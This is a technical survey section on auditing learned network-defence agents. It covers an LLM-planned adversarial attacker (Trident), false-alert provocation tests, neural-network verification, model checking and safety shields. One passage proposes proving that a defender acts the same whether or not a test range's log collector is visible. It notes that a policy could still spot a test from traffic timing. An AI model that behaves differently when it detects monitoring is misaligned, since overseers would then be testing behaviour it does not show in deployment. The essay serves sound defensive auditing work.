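Trident uses three language models. The first summarises the log of a past attack. The second, the planner, reads the summary and proposes a strategy in general terms. The third turns the strategy into a short program. The program controls the attacker for a whole episode in an isolated sandbox, against a defender whose weights don't change. Trident scores the log of that episode and uses the score to train the planner, the only one of the three models that learns.

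For each summary, the planner proposes eight strategies, and training compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here rᵢ is the score of strategy i. If seven strategies score 10 and the eighth scores 18, the eighth gets a value of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so the planner becomes more likely to propose strategies like the eighth.

The score rises when the attacker takes control of machines or completes damaging actions, and falls when its attempts fail. It does not include the defender's return, although the two had a strong negative correlation in CAGE 4 (between −0.87 and −0.94).

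In CAGE 4, the programs adjust only how the stock attacker chooses its actions and targets and how it interprets what it observes. In CyberWheel, the other simulator, they choose only the next target. Trident therefore searches for better ways to combine steps the simulator already contains, and can't discover a new technique.

### Five defenders, five trained attackers

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of five defenders. The CAGE 4 results average 500 episodes of 500 steps and the CyberWheel results 188 episodes of 100 steps, with three independent runs of each. They also trained ordinary reinforcement-learning attackers with PPO for comparison. In CAGE 4, the PPO attackers had more than three times as much simulated experience as Trident's attackers.

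| Defender | Stock attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Change from stock to Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 | 930% worse |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −271.88 | −849.85 | 541% worse |
| A second H-MARL version | −940.87 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 | 138% worse |
| MARL | −171.09 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 | 903% worse |
| PPO defender (CyberWheel) | 4,574.59 | −66.35 | 35.70 | 99% worse |

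The four CAGE 4 percentages average 628%, the paper's headline figure, compared with 36% for the PPO attackers. But in CyberWheel, the PPO attacker left the defender with a slightly lower return than Trident did, so Trident outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning in only one of the two simulators.

Training made a large difference to the planner. Without it, the same model increased losses in CAGE 4 by an average of 183%. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, increased them by 49%, but the researchers had developed their prompts around the smaller model. The figures for both untrained planners also exclude runs in which the program crashed, while Trident's include them.

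### Reading a percentage of a negative return

A perfect score in CAGE 4 is zero, so a degradation of 628% means that losses grew by 628%. KEEP's loss grew from 202 to 2,084 points, about 10.3 times as large, which the paper reports as a degradation of 930%.

Each percentage depends heavily on how much the defender lost to the stock attacker. The second H-MARL version has the smallest percentage in the table, yet it lost 1,301 more points to Trident than to the stock attacker. H-MARL Expert lost only 717 more, but its percentage is about four times as high because its original loss was so small. Adding up all four defenders' losses before comparing them gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%.

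The percentage drop also depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the simulator added 1,000 points to every episode, KEEP's return would fall from 798 to −1,084, a drop of 236%, with no change in what anyone did on the network. The difference in points would stay the same. Masukawa and colleagues do not report how a defender that does nothing scores against the same attacker, which would help show how much harm the learned defender still prevents.

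The 99% fall in CyberWheel may reflect an attacker avoiding decoys rather than damaging more real servers. The defender's return there is positive and comes mainly from misleading the attacker with decoys. One of Trident's strategies was to abandon suspicious machines after repeated failures, which would reduce that return even if the damage to real servers stayed the same.

### A hand-written attacker that did similar damage

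Wrecker, the more destructive attacker in the CAGE 4 audit, suggests that finding these weaknesses may not require a trained model. Rice and colleagues chose its settings by hand, without a search, in the format that Trident's planner uses. Wrecker gains full control of machines faster than the stock attacker, spends more of its time on them taking damaging actions, and tends to return to machines it already controls.

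Wrecker increased the losses of both H-MARL Expert and KEEP about sixfold, taking H-MARL Expert's score from −136.43 to −842.76. Trident's trained attacker took H-MARL Expert to almost the same score, −849.85. It did far more damage to KEEP than Wrecker did, but Masukawa and colleagues had retrained KEEP themselves, so the two KEEP results may not be for equivalent defenders.

Rice and colleagues also tried milder versions of Wrecker. Against a version with Wrecker's faster progress but no preference for machines it already controlled, KEEP scored −317. It scored −773 when the attacker put 32% of its weight on such machines, and −1,116 at Wrecker's full setting of 64%. Most of the extra damage therefore came from this preference. The decline was fairly gradual, with no sign of a threshold at which KEEP's behaviour suddenly changed.

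Much of the loss was also avoidable in principle. A simple rule that was always given the intruders' locations would have scored about −275 against Wrecker, an estimate derived from the audit's figures.

Adding more scripted attackers doesn't necessarily make a test harder. The audit ran KEEP against eight of the scripted attackers that Masukawa and colleagues used to generate training data, and seven were easier for KEEP than the stock attacker. Harder attackers make the results noisier. Against Wrecker, the standard error of KEEP's 100-episode average was 32 points, about five times as large as before.

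Training a defender against a damaging attacker, as the double oracle method does, may recover little of the loss. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker from three random seeds, and the average gains were 26, 72 and 109 points, compared with the 928 it had lost. When they trained and tested against a milder Wrecker instead, two of the three continued versions did worse than the original. An organisation that retrains a defender after a failed test needs to test the new version from the beginning.

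### A collapse in return is not evidence of aggression

Trident's results show that these defenders perform much worse when the attacker changes. Masukawa and colleagues report returns but not how many healthy machines the defenders disrupted, so it isn't clear from the results whether the defenders over-respond.

Two invented defenders show how the same return can hide opposite faults.

| Per episode | Defender A | Defender B |
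|---|---|---|
| Completed restores | 60 | 300 |
| Restores of clean machines | 20 | 280 |
| Points lost to the attacker's damage | 820 | 150 |
| Restore penalties | 60 | 300 |
| Points lost because restores interrupted users | 20 | 450 |
| Return | −900 | −900 |

Defender A barely responds while the attacker does its damage. Defender B keeps the attacker out and does most of the damage itself.

For the real defenders, the rules of CAGE 4 limit how many points the penalty for Restores can take away. Five agents that need five steps for each Restore can complete at most 500 in an episode, so the penalty can't exceed 500 points if each agent waits for one Restore to finish before starting another. KEEP lost 2,084 points to Trident, so at least 1,584 came from something other than this penalty. But those points include work that users lost while the defender was restoring their machines, so needless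 restores could still have contributed to the loss.

In the audit's counts for Wrecker, KEEP restored about as many machines as it did against the stock attacker, and H-MARL Expert restored only about four more per episode. The counts don't show whether either defender chose the right machines.

### The log that would test for over-response

Trident could test for aggressive responses if the sandbox recorded more. As in any audit of restores, the record would need to include each order, whether it ran, the machine's true state when the defender decided, and the alerts the defender had received. A test with trained attackers would also need to record what user work each action interrupted and whether each alert came from an intrusion, an ordinary user or deliberate noise from the attacker.

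The auditor would then run the same defender on the same starting networks against both the stock attacker and the trained one. If the defender restored more clean machines against the trained attacker, that would show that this attacker makes the defender more disruptive, regardless of the return.

The search would also need a different goal. Trident deducts points from the attacker for failed attempts, some of which would probably raise alerts. Its training therefore steers the planner away from the noisy behaviour most likely to provoke a defender. An auditor looking for over-response could score each attacker with

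J = D − λM,

where D is the user work lost to restores of clean machines, M is the number of machines the attacker took over, and λ sets how much weight M gets. Raising λ favours attackers that cause a lot of disruption while posing little real threat, which is where a disproportionate response is easiest to recognise.

### Provoking a defender with false alarms

An attacker who can't break into a server might still get the defender to wipe it. If one suspicious-looking connection is enough to trigger a Restore, an intruder with a foothold on a single workstation could take much of the network offline by sending such connections to healthy machines.

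Suppose a network has 100 machines and 20 of them have an intruder. Alerts appear on 10 of the infected machines and, by mistake, on 8 of the clean ones. A defender that restores every machine with an alert resets 18 machines, 8 of them needlessly. Now the attacker triggers false alerts on 40 of the 80 clean machines. The defender resets 50 machines, 40 of them needlessly. The chance that a machine with an alert is infected has fallen from 56% to 20%, the same as for a machine picked at random, so the alerts no longer help the defender find infected machines.

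Whether this counts as aggression depends on what the defender could observe. If each alert looks genuine and the defender sees only one machine, it has mostly been misled. If it can see that the number of machines with alerts has jumped from 18 to 50 in a few minutes, it has evidence that alerts have become less reliable, and continuing to wipe machines after a single alert would be disproportionate.

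CAGE 4 includes false alerts from ordinary users, but they occur at a fixed rate, so a defender could learn to rely on that rate. A provocation test would keep the real intrusion the same and raise the number of false alerts in steps. A restrained defender should analyse more machines as false alerts increase, and its needless restores should level off. The auditor should also hide a real attack among the false alerts, because a defender that ignores alerts would pass the first part. The published Trident results include no such test.

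### When a search finds nothing

Finding an attacker that makes the defender wipe healthy machines proves that the behaviour exists, at least in that simulator. A search that finds no such attacker is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent. The 3/n bound does not apply, because the search doesn't draw its attackers at random from the ones the defender will face. The lowest return among the attackers tried is never below W(d), but the search doesn't show how far above W(d) it is.

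The PPO attackers in the Trident experiments are an example of a failed search. Against the second H-MARL version, the PPO attacker lowered the defender's score only to −315, while the stock script had already lowered it to −941 and Trident later lowered it to −2,242. Someone who had run only the PPO search might have concluded that this defender was fairly robust.

Trident's main results also understate the worst case. To test the design, Masukawa and colleagues removed the step that repairs faulty programs, then trained three attackers against H-MARL Expert. The defender scored −646, −741 and −1,358, whereas its scores in the three runs with the repair step were all close to −850. The paper treats the −1,358 as an outlier that shows how unstable training becomes without repairs. For an auditor, it is the most important of the six results because it is the defender's lowest score. An audit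 should therefore report the worst result from all its runs as well as the average.

A negative result is stronger evidence if the auditor has checked that the search can find a known weakness. Wrecker would make a reasonable first check in CAGE 4, because it uses the same format as Trident's strategies. If the search can't lower H-MARL Expert's score at least as far as Wrecker did, it has missed an attacker it could have found. For over-response, the auditor could modify copies of the defender so that they wipe healthy servers after a particular series of alerts, then see how often the search discovers this. If it finds the fault in nine copies out of ten, a clean result on the real defender is reasonable evidence against faults of that kind. It would still be weak evidence about behaviour that depends on something the simulated attacker can't influence, such as the date or the presence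 of a monitoring system.

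## Proving what a policy network will do in a single decision

Besides searching for attackers, an auditor who has the defender's weights can sometimes determine for certain whether any observation in a given range could make the defender take a forbidden action. Neural-network verification treats the policy as a mathematical function and either proves that no observation in the range produces that action or returns one that does.

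The method needs no attacker or simulated episodes, and a proof covers every observation in the range, including any that testing would never produce. But the auditor has to state the range and the forbidden output as exact numerical conditions.

### Stating the question

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes a query as a network N, an input condition P and an output condition Q. The verifier looks for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) are both true. Q describes the behaviour the auditor wants to rule out, so "unsatisfiable" means that no input satisfying P produces that behaviour, while "satisfiable" comes with an input that does. A verifier can also run out of time and give neither answer.

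Take an invented defender that watches one machine and chooses between isolating and monitoring it. Its inputs are the alert strength a and the machine's importance c, both from 0 to 1. It scores the two actions as

Isolate = 2·max(0, a + 0.5c − 0.6), Monitor = 0.3,

and takes the action with the higher score. The max(0, ·) part is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common component of policy networks that replaces negative values with zero. The auditor wants to prove that an alert of 0.2 or less never leads to isolation, however important the machine. P is therefore 0 ≤ a ≤ 0.2 and 0 ≤ c ≤ 1, and Q is Isolate ≥ Monitor.

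### Interval bounds

The simplest method carries the whole input range through the network one operation at a time, keeping only the lowest and highest possible values. Here a + 0.5c − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and 0.1. The ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 0.1, and doubling it gives Isolate a score between 0 and 0.2. Monitor always scores 0.3, so the property holds for every observation in the range.

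If a may reach 0.3, the upper bound on Isolate rises to 0.4 and the proof fails. A failed bound does not prove that a counterexample exists, because the true maximum may be lower than the bound. Here, the point a = 0.3, c = 1 scores 0.4, so the defender would isolate the most important machine on an alert of 0.3. For that machine, the two scores are equal at a = 0.25.

In larger networks, intervals are often too loose because they are calculated as if quantities that depend on the same input varied independently. Suppose Monitor scored 0.1 + 0.3c instead, with a still at most 0.2. Monitor then ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and Isolate from 0 to 0.2, so the ranges overlap and the bounds can't prove which action scores higher. But Monitor can't score 0.1 while Isolate scores 0.2, because the first happens only when c is 0 and the second only when c is 1.

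Splitting the range solves this. For c up to 0.5, Isolate scores 0 and Monitor scores at least 0.1. For c from 0.5 to 1, Isolate scores at most 0.2 and Monitor scores at least 0.25. Monitor therefore scores higher in both halves, which completes the proof. Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this process, and the better ones use bounds that are linear functions of the inputs, which lose less information than fixed intervals.

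### Exact solving

An exact solver uses the fact that a ReLU has only two modes. A ReLU outputs zero when it is off and its input when it is on. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network's whole calculation is linear.

For the second version of Monitor, the solver would consider two cases. With the ReLU off, Isolate scores 0 and Monitor scores at least 0.1. With the ReLU on, Isolate's lead over Monitor is 2a + 0.7c − 1.3, which is at most −0.2 when a is at most 0.2. Isolate can't win in either case, so the property holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which are general tools for logical formulas that include arithmetic, carry out this kind of case analysis.

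Mixed-integer programming gives the choice of mode to an optimiser as a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the ReLU's input, y its output, and l and u are bounds on z with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. The optimiser then maximises the score for Isolate minus the score for Monitor. In the original example with a up to 0.3, it would find a maximum of 0.1 at the point (0.3, 1). A negative maximum would have proved that Monitor scores higher than Isolate for every allowed input.

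A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off modes. Eliyahu and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Solvers reduce the work by first calculating bounds on each ReLU's input. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always on or always off within the range being checked, the solver doesn't need to consider both modes.

### Top choices and sampled actions

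The proof for alerts up to 0.2 covers a defender that always takes its top-scoring action. Many learned defenders instead draw an action at random, using probabilities from a softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score. At scores of 0.2 for Isolate and 0.3 for Monitor, the probability of isolation is

e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^0.3) ≈ 47.5%.

So the same network, with the same valid proof, isolates the machine almost half the time. Over ten such decisions, the probability that it isolates the machine at least once is about 99.8%.

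*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) leaves sampled choices between discrete actions as an open problem, because softmax is hard to encode in existing verifiers. An auditor who only wants to keep one action rare doesn't need to encode softmax. If some other action always scores at least ln((1 − ε)/ε) more than Isolate, the probability of isolation is at most ε. A verifier can check this condition because it depends only on the scores. For ε = 1%, the gap must be about 4.6, compared with 0.1 in the example. Even then, a defender could isolate machines about five times on average in a 500-step episode.

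Making the defender always take its top choice after training would make the simpler proof apply, but it may also badly weaken the defence, as it did with KEEP.

### Three learned controllers

Eliyahu and colleagues showed early on that verifiers could handle learned controllers for computer systems. Their tool, whiRL, passes queries to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. They applied it to Aurora, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet; Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; and DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computing cluster.

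| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Lower the sending rate when packet loss is high and delay is low | Violated in a single decision |
| Aurora | Eventually change the rate on an excellent network | No violation within 10 decisions |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate on an excellent network | Violated |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate if high loss persists | No violation within 8 decisions, then timed out |
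| Pensieve | Eventually leave the lowest quality when downloads are fast | Violated |
| Pensieve | Eventually drop to the lowest quality when downloads are slow | No violation within 8 decisions |
| DeepRM | Four rules on when to start a job or wait | Three violated, each in a single decision |

The requirements with "eventually" in them concern sequences of decisions, which need the methods of the next section. Aurora's single-decision failure is closer to what someone auditing a cyber-defence agent would look for. whiRL searched states in which at least half of the packets were failing to arrive and found one in which Aurora kept its sending rate unchanged. DeepRM broke two of its four rules, both of which required it to start nothing when processor and memory were fully in use. The paper is inconsistent about which of the other two rules held. The DeepRM queries took seconds.

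Eliyahu and colleagues warn against judging the original systems by these failures. They had retrained Aurora with ReLUs because Marabou couldn't handle its original activation functions, and had trained versions of Pensieve and DeepRM that always choose the highest-scoring action. Some of the systems also have hand-written checks that override the network. An auditor has to include any such code in the query, or the verifier may report a violation that the code would have blocked.

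The researchers suspect that Pensieve avoided high quality on slow connections because its reward heavily penalised pauses in playback, but gave it less incentive to use a fast connection well. An auditor might suspect this kind of gap from reading the reward, and the verifier found a specific input as evidence of it.

### What newer verifiers can handle

The 2021 controllers were small. Eliyahu and colleagues list 20 neurons for DeepRM, 48 for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve. Earlier queries about such controllers also tended to fix a particular situation and check small changes around it. Zangooei and colleagues check whole ranges of situations by comparing two copies of the same policy. In the form their robustness experiments use, the property for a policy π with numbered actions is

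|π(x + s) − π(x)| < d, for every x in the range and every s with |sᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here s is a small change to the observation, ε limits its size, and d is the smallest change in action that counts as disproportionate. The diffRL tool lists every pair of actions at least d apart. For each pair, it checks whether the first copy of the network could choose one action while the second chooses the other. If no pair is possible, the property holds.

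Verification of CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, found a lightly loaded state in which changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. The controller had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, but a tester trying states at random might never have found this state.

The size of a network still affects how many queries solvers can answer. Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve, with 27,142 and 103,174 parameters, that earned almost the same reward. With a limit of ten minutes per query, about 45% fewer queries went unanswered for the smaller version. For about 60% of the queries answered on the larger version, only one of the two solvers tried gave an answer, so an auditor should use several. An auditor also has to repeat the proofs after any retraining, because some queries that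 were safe at one stage of training became unsafe later.

The range of inputs checked matters at least as much. All three properties of a nine-input version of Aurora held when each input stayed within the middle 70% of its range, and all three failed over the full range. With nine inputs, that restriction leaves only about 4% of the input space (0.7⁹). The excluded part contains the extreme readings, which an attack may be especially likely to produce.

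A yearly competition compares neural network verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters and small changes to its input, affecting anything from one pixel to the whole image. A verifier may still prove little about a network in the benchmark set, and small changes around one image cover a far narrower range than everything a defender might observe.

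Other benchmarks are more like an audit of a defender. Five are learned controllers for video quality, with limits on their errors and rules about which way their outputs should move. An aerospace company contributed if-then rules that require the output to stay in a certain range whenever the inputs are within theirs, much like the isolation example. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, also supports several activation functions besides ReLU, so an auditor may no longer need to retrain a policy as Eliyahu and colleagues did with Aurora.

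A proof can still be wrong in practice if scores are nearly tied. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each number as they run the network. An auditor can allow for this by proving that Monitor's score is the highest by some margin. Verifiers can also have bugs, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but awards only 10 for a right one. An auditor can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check, which is another reason to use more than one verifier.

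### A power-grid defender, but no verified network defender

No one appears to have published a proof about the policy of a learned defender for a computer network, in CAGE or elsewhere. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the winning CAGE 2 entry had fewer weights than the smaller Pensieve network. Observations in the CAGE 2 simulator also consist of bits, which a mixed-integer solver can represent directly. CAGE 4 would be harder, because KEEP samples its actions and takes as input a graph whose size changes between episodes.

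The nearest published case is an agent that protects a power grid. Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, trained the agent to respond to attacks by disconnecting customers, reducing generation or cutting power lines. They then checked it with a verifier that passes a set of observations through the network layer by layer and splits the set in two wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. The check took 20 minutes.

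Their first property treated any grid frequency outside 59.5 to 60.5 Hz as unsafe, and the verifier found counterexamples. They then widened the safe range to 58 to 62 Hz, beyond which customers' equipment may be damaged, and the agent passed. The wider limits can reasonably be defended, but an auditor should report both results because the change in the property is what changed the outcome.

It is also unclear what the proof establishes. The network outputs protective actions, but the forbidden set consists of grid frequencies, and Maiti and Dey don't explain how the verifier derives frequencies from actions. Even if the verifier does this correctly, a limit on frequency doesn't limit how many customers the agent disconnects. In one simulated attack, the agent cut generation by 10% and disconnected 5% of the load while the frequency was still in the narrower safe range. That response may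 have been justified, since an attack was under way, but checking this property would not have caught an excessive one.

### Turning "disproportionate" into a formula

An auditor of a network defender would have the same difficulty. No verifier accepts "do not over-respond" as a query, so the auditor must define an excessive response in terms of the defender's inputs and outputs. In the isolation example, a response was excessive if the alert was at most 0.2, which was an arbitrary limit. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds were "fairly ad hoc". It would be more useful to report that the property holds for every limit below 0.25 and fails at 0.25 and above. The organisation could then decide whether isolating its most important machine on an alert of 0.25 is acceptable.

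A formula can refer only to what the defender observes. An auditor might prove that the defender never restores a machine without an alert, which corresponds to the evidence score in the CAGE 4 audit. But the policy's inputs do not include whether the machine has an intruder, so no proof about the policy alone can establish that its restores are correct. The inputs may also lack past alerts. In CAGE 4, the formula could mention an earlier alert only if the defender keeps a record of it.

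Comparing two copies of the policy avoids some arbitrary thresholds. The auditor could rank actions by how much they disrupt users, then prove that a slight increase in alert strength never moves the defender from analysing a machine to isolating it. Someone has to choose the ranking because a defender's actions, unlike radio units or video qualities, have no natural order. A defender that isolates the same server whatever it observes would also pass, because its action never changes. Zangooei and colleagues suggest comparing a policy with a safe baseline, which would catch this. For a network defender, the baseline could be the organisation's existing playbook, and the verifier could search for observations where the defender wipes a machine that the playbook would only analyse. People would still have to judge whether the defender or the playbook was right.

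The same technique could test for one kind of evasive behaviour. If an input k shows whether the test range's log collector is responding, the auditor can try to prove that

π(x, k = 0) = π(x, k = 1) for every other observation x.

Such a proof would cover every combination of the other inputs, which a set of test episodes would not. But it works only if the auditor already suspects the collector and the signal reaches the policy as an identifiable input. A defender that recognised the test range from traffic timing could satisfy the formula and still behave differently there.

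It is just as easy to leave an action out of the formula. Suppose the example defender could also block the machine's whole segment and gave that action a score of 0.35c. The proof that it never isolates a machine on a weak alert would still hold, but for any machine with an importance above about 0.86, the defender would respond to that alert by blocking the whole segment.

These properties also treat each decision separately. An agent that isolates a machine only after a strong alert could still isolate all hundred machines on a network, one by one, during an afternoon of strong false alerts. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that input-output checks are not enough for such agents because their decisions and their environment affect each other over time.

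## Proving what can happen over a whole incident: model checking and shields

An auditor might prove that a defender never has more than a 0.1% chance of isolating a healthy machine in any one decision. A defender that is at that limit on every step of a 500-step episode still has a 39.4% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of isolating at least one. The proof also doesn't show how often the defender gets near the limit, which depends on the situations that its actions and the attacker's create. To calculate the risk over a whole incident, the auditor needs both the policy and a model of the network.

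### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the network's possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. Once the trained policy π makes the choices, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

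The auditor marks the forbidden states. Software then finds x(s), the probability of ever reaching one from state s, by solving

x(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s, s′) · x(s′),

where x is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 in any state that can't lead to one.

In an invented example, a defender watches one healthy machine. At each step it wrongly isolates the machine with probability 0.001, and an attacker infects the machine with probability 0.01. An infection ends the incident, because this defender always handles infections correctly. The probability x that the defender wrongly isolates the machine during the incident satisfies x = 0.001 + 0.989x, so x is about 9.1%. If infection is ten times less likely at each step, x rises to 50%, because the defender has more steps in which to make the mistake. The policy is the same in both cases, so the result depends on the model as much as on the policy.

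Policies that sample their actions cause no difficulty here, since each π(a | s) is a number in the sum. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) deals with such policies. The number of states is a harder problem. The tool COOL-MC reduces it by starting from the initial state and querying the policy only in states the policy can reach (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026). The recent applications are in other fields, where *COOL-MC* (2026) checks a policy for maintaining a network of bridges and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) checks one for treating patients. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extends the approach to several learned agents that take turns.

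An auditor may not need to query the policy in every state. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use the model to compute the best and worst chance of staying safe that any policy could have from each state. They rank states by how much a single choice of action changes the best chance, query the policy in the highest-ranked states, fix its actions there in the model, and repeat. Once the worst chance from a state is high enough, the policy is proven safe from that state "under the given model". The method suits an auditor who can give the agent made-up observations but can't read its weights, although it requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

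### An early check on an agent with an adversary

In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) applied model checking to an agent trained to cross a 36-cell grid while a second learning agent tries to collide with it. They built a Markov chain from the trained agent's estimates of future reward and computed its chance of reaching the far corner within 100 steps. The chance was 0 for three of the four versions they trained and 10% for the fourth, whose reward included a term for distance from the goal.

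One of the versions with no chance of reaching its goal had a collision rate of almost zero. It failed because it avoided the adversary too thoroughly. A test that counted only collisions would have passed it, just as a test that counted only intrusions would pass a defender that disconnects everything.

The chain is questionable because its states include the agent's position but not the adversary's, and the agent changes course when it sees the adversary nearby. The version with a 10% chance of success averaged about 23 points per episode during training, whereas an agent that failed nine times in ten would have averaged about −80. Unless the added reward term explains the gap, the chain doesn't describe this agent well.

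### A constraint solver in the decision loop

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) builds formal checks into the defending agent. Detectors in a simulated network of 100 or 200 devices gave each device a risk score. The agent adjusted the score above which it wiped and reinstalled devices, and decided how many detectors to run on a limited energy supply.

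At each step the policy proposes an action, and an SMT solver checks whether any plan could carry it out while keeping expected energy use under a limit and leaving every device with a minimum number of active detectors. If no plan exists, the agent receives a penalty and proposes another action before anything changes on the network. If one does, the agent acts, the attacker moves, and the agent checks the result against two more constraints, on actual energy use and on the loss from reimaging healthy devices. Breaking either constraint brings another penalty. A separate module turns repeated bad experiences into new constraints.

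Dutta and colleagues report that the trained agent defeats attackers in 99% of cases, meaning that it removed the attacker from every device before the attacker compromised half of them. This figure doesn't measure in how many runs the agent kept to its constraints.

Only the constraint on reimaging healthy devices concerns over-response. The solver can't enforce it in advance, because the agent can't be certain whether a device was compromised until it reimages it. The penalty may teach the agent restraint but doesn't prevent it from reimaging healthy devices. Dutta and colleagues don't report how many healthy devices the agent reimaged or how often it exceeded the limit. They do report that it stopped their most aggressive attacker quickly, but with actions that incurred comparatively large deductions from its reward. Reimaging incurs a deduction, and reimaging a healthy device incurs an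 extra one, so needless reimaging could account for some of the total.

The solver also considers one action at a time. An action can satisfy every constraint and still leave the defender with no acceptable move later.

### A safety game on three machines

In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) look ahead by treating defence as a safety game. The defender and attacker take turns, and the defender loses if the network ever enters a state that breaks the specification.

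A small invented network illustrates the method: a gateway links to a database, which links to a backup server. The attacker starts on the gateway. On its turn, it can pass or infect a clean machine that an infected one links to. The defender can isolate a machine, reconnect an isolated one in a clean state, or wait. The specification has two rules: the database and the backup must never both be infected, and at least two machines must stay connected.

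The computation works backwards from the positions that break a rule. Suppose it is the attacker's turn, the database is infected and the backup is clean. The attacker can infect the backup, so this position is lost. Now suppose it is the defender's turn, the gateway is isolated, the database is infected and the backup is clean. This position is also lost, because isolating another machine would leave only one connected, and any other move lets the attacker infect the backup.

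In general, the set of lost positions grows by

Lostₖ₊₁ = Lostₖ ∪ {attacker's turn, some move leads into Lostₖ} ∪ {defender's turn, every move leads into Lostₖ}.

Once no more positions can be added, the remaining ones form the winning region, where the defender can satisfy the specification forever, whatever the attacker does. The starting position is in this region, so a safe defence exists on this network.

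The shield is a table of the moves that keep the defender inside the winning region. Here is its entry for when the attacker has just infected the database and the gateway is still infected.

| Defender's move | What follows | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the database | The attacker can't reach the backup | Permitted |
| Isolate the backup | The attacker can't infect the backup | Permitted |
| Isolate the gateway | The attacker infects the backup from the database | Forbidden |
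| Wait | The attacker infects the backup from the database | Forbidden |

Isolating the backup is an odd move to permit, since the backup is healthy. It also leaves the defender stuck, because isolating a second machine would break the rule on connections, and if the defender reconnects the backup, the attacker infects it. The specification then stays satisfied forever, even though no clean machine is in service.

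### Five certified networks

Hsain and Almuhammadi's network has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup. One of its six links is a forgotten VPN connection that lets an attacker reach the workstation from the gateway without going through the web server. The attacker can also destroy machines, but only twice. The specification says that the database and backup must never both be compromised or destroyed, and that at least three machines must keep running.

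The game has 150,000 positions when each one includes whose turn it is and the bookkeeping for these rules. Of these, 100,000 already break the specification. The backward computation rules out another 26,270 in four rounds, leaving 23,730 in the winning region, including the starting position.

The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker against each other, restricting both to moves that stay in the winning region, and measured the average share of clean machines. They repeated the analysis with four changes to the network or the rules.

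| Configuration | Winning positions | Average share of moves the shield permits | Machines clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Fully connected, except that only the database links to the backup | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| Attacker can destroy machines without limit | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay in operation | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| No VPN bypass | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

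All five networks are certified defensible, which means the starting position is in the winning region. The fully connected network and the one without the bypass differ by only 548 winning positions, but the defender kept about one in five machines clean on the fully connected network and about four in five on the other.

The certificate depends on whether the attacker can force a violation. Isolating a machine works the same way regardless of how many links the network has, and neither change to the links affects which machines the attacker can eventually reach. But with 13 links instead of 5, the attacker has more routes and shorter ones, so it can reinfect machines sooner. The specification allows this as long as the infections don't include both the database and the backup.

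The certificates are exact within the model, but the shares of machines kept clean come from learned play. Both players still chose a tenth of their moves at random in the episodes that produced those shares, and a better-trained defender might keep more machines clean. The configuration with the most winning positions had that many because its requirement was weakened, so a larger winning region doesn't necessarily mean a better network.

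### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A certificate shows that at least one safe defence exists. The same computation produces the shield, which would keep any policy safe within the model if it filtered the policy's actions from the start. But the certificate doesn't show that a particular trained policy is safe without the shield.

Suppose a policy for the three-machine network isolates an infected database 98% of the time and waits the other 2%. A safe defence exists, but this policy isn't one. Over ten such infections, it has an 18% chance of letting the attacker take the backup as well. A filter removes the forbidden moves and rescales the remaining probabilities, which *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) expresses as

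π_filtered(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Σ_a′ π(a′ | s) · S(s, a′),

where S is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The filtered policy always isolates the database, so it is safe. A policy that isolated the backup 98% of the time would also be safe once filtered, and would leave the network with no clean machine in service.

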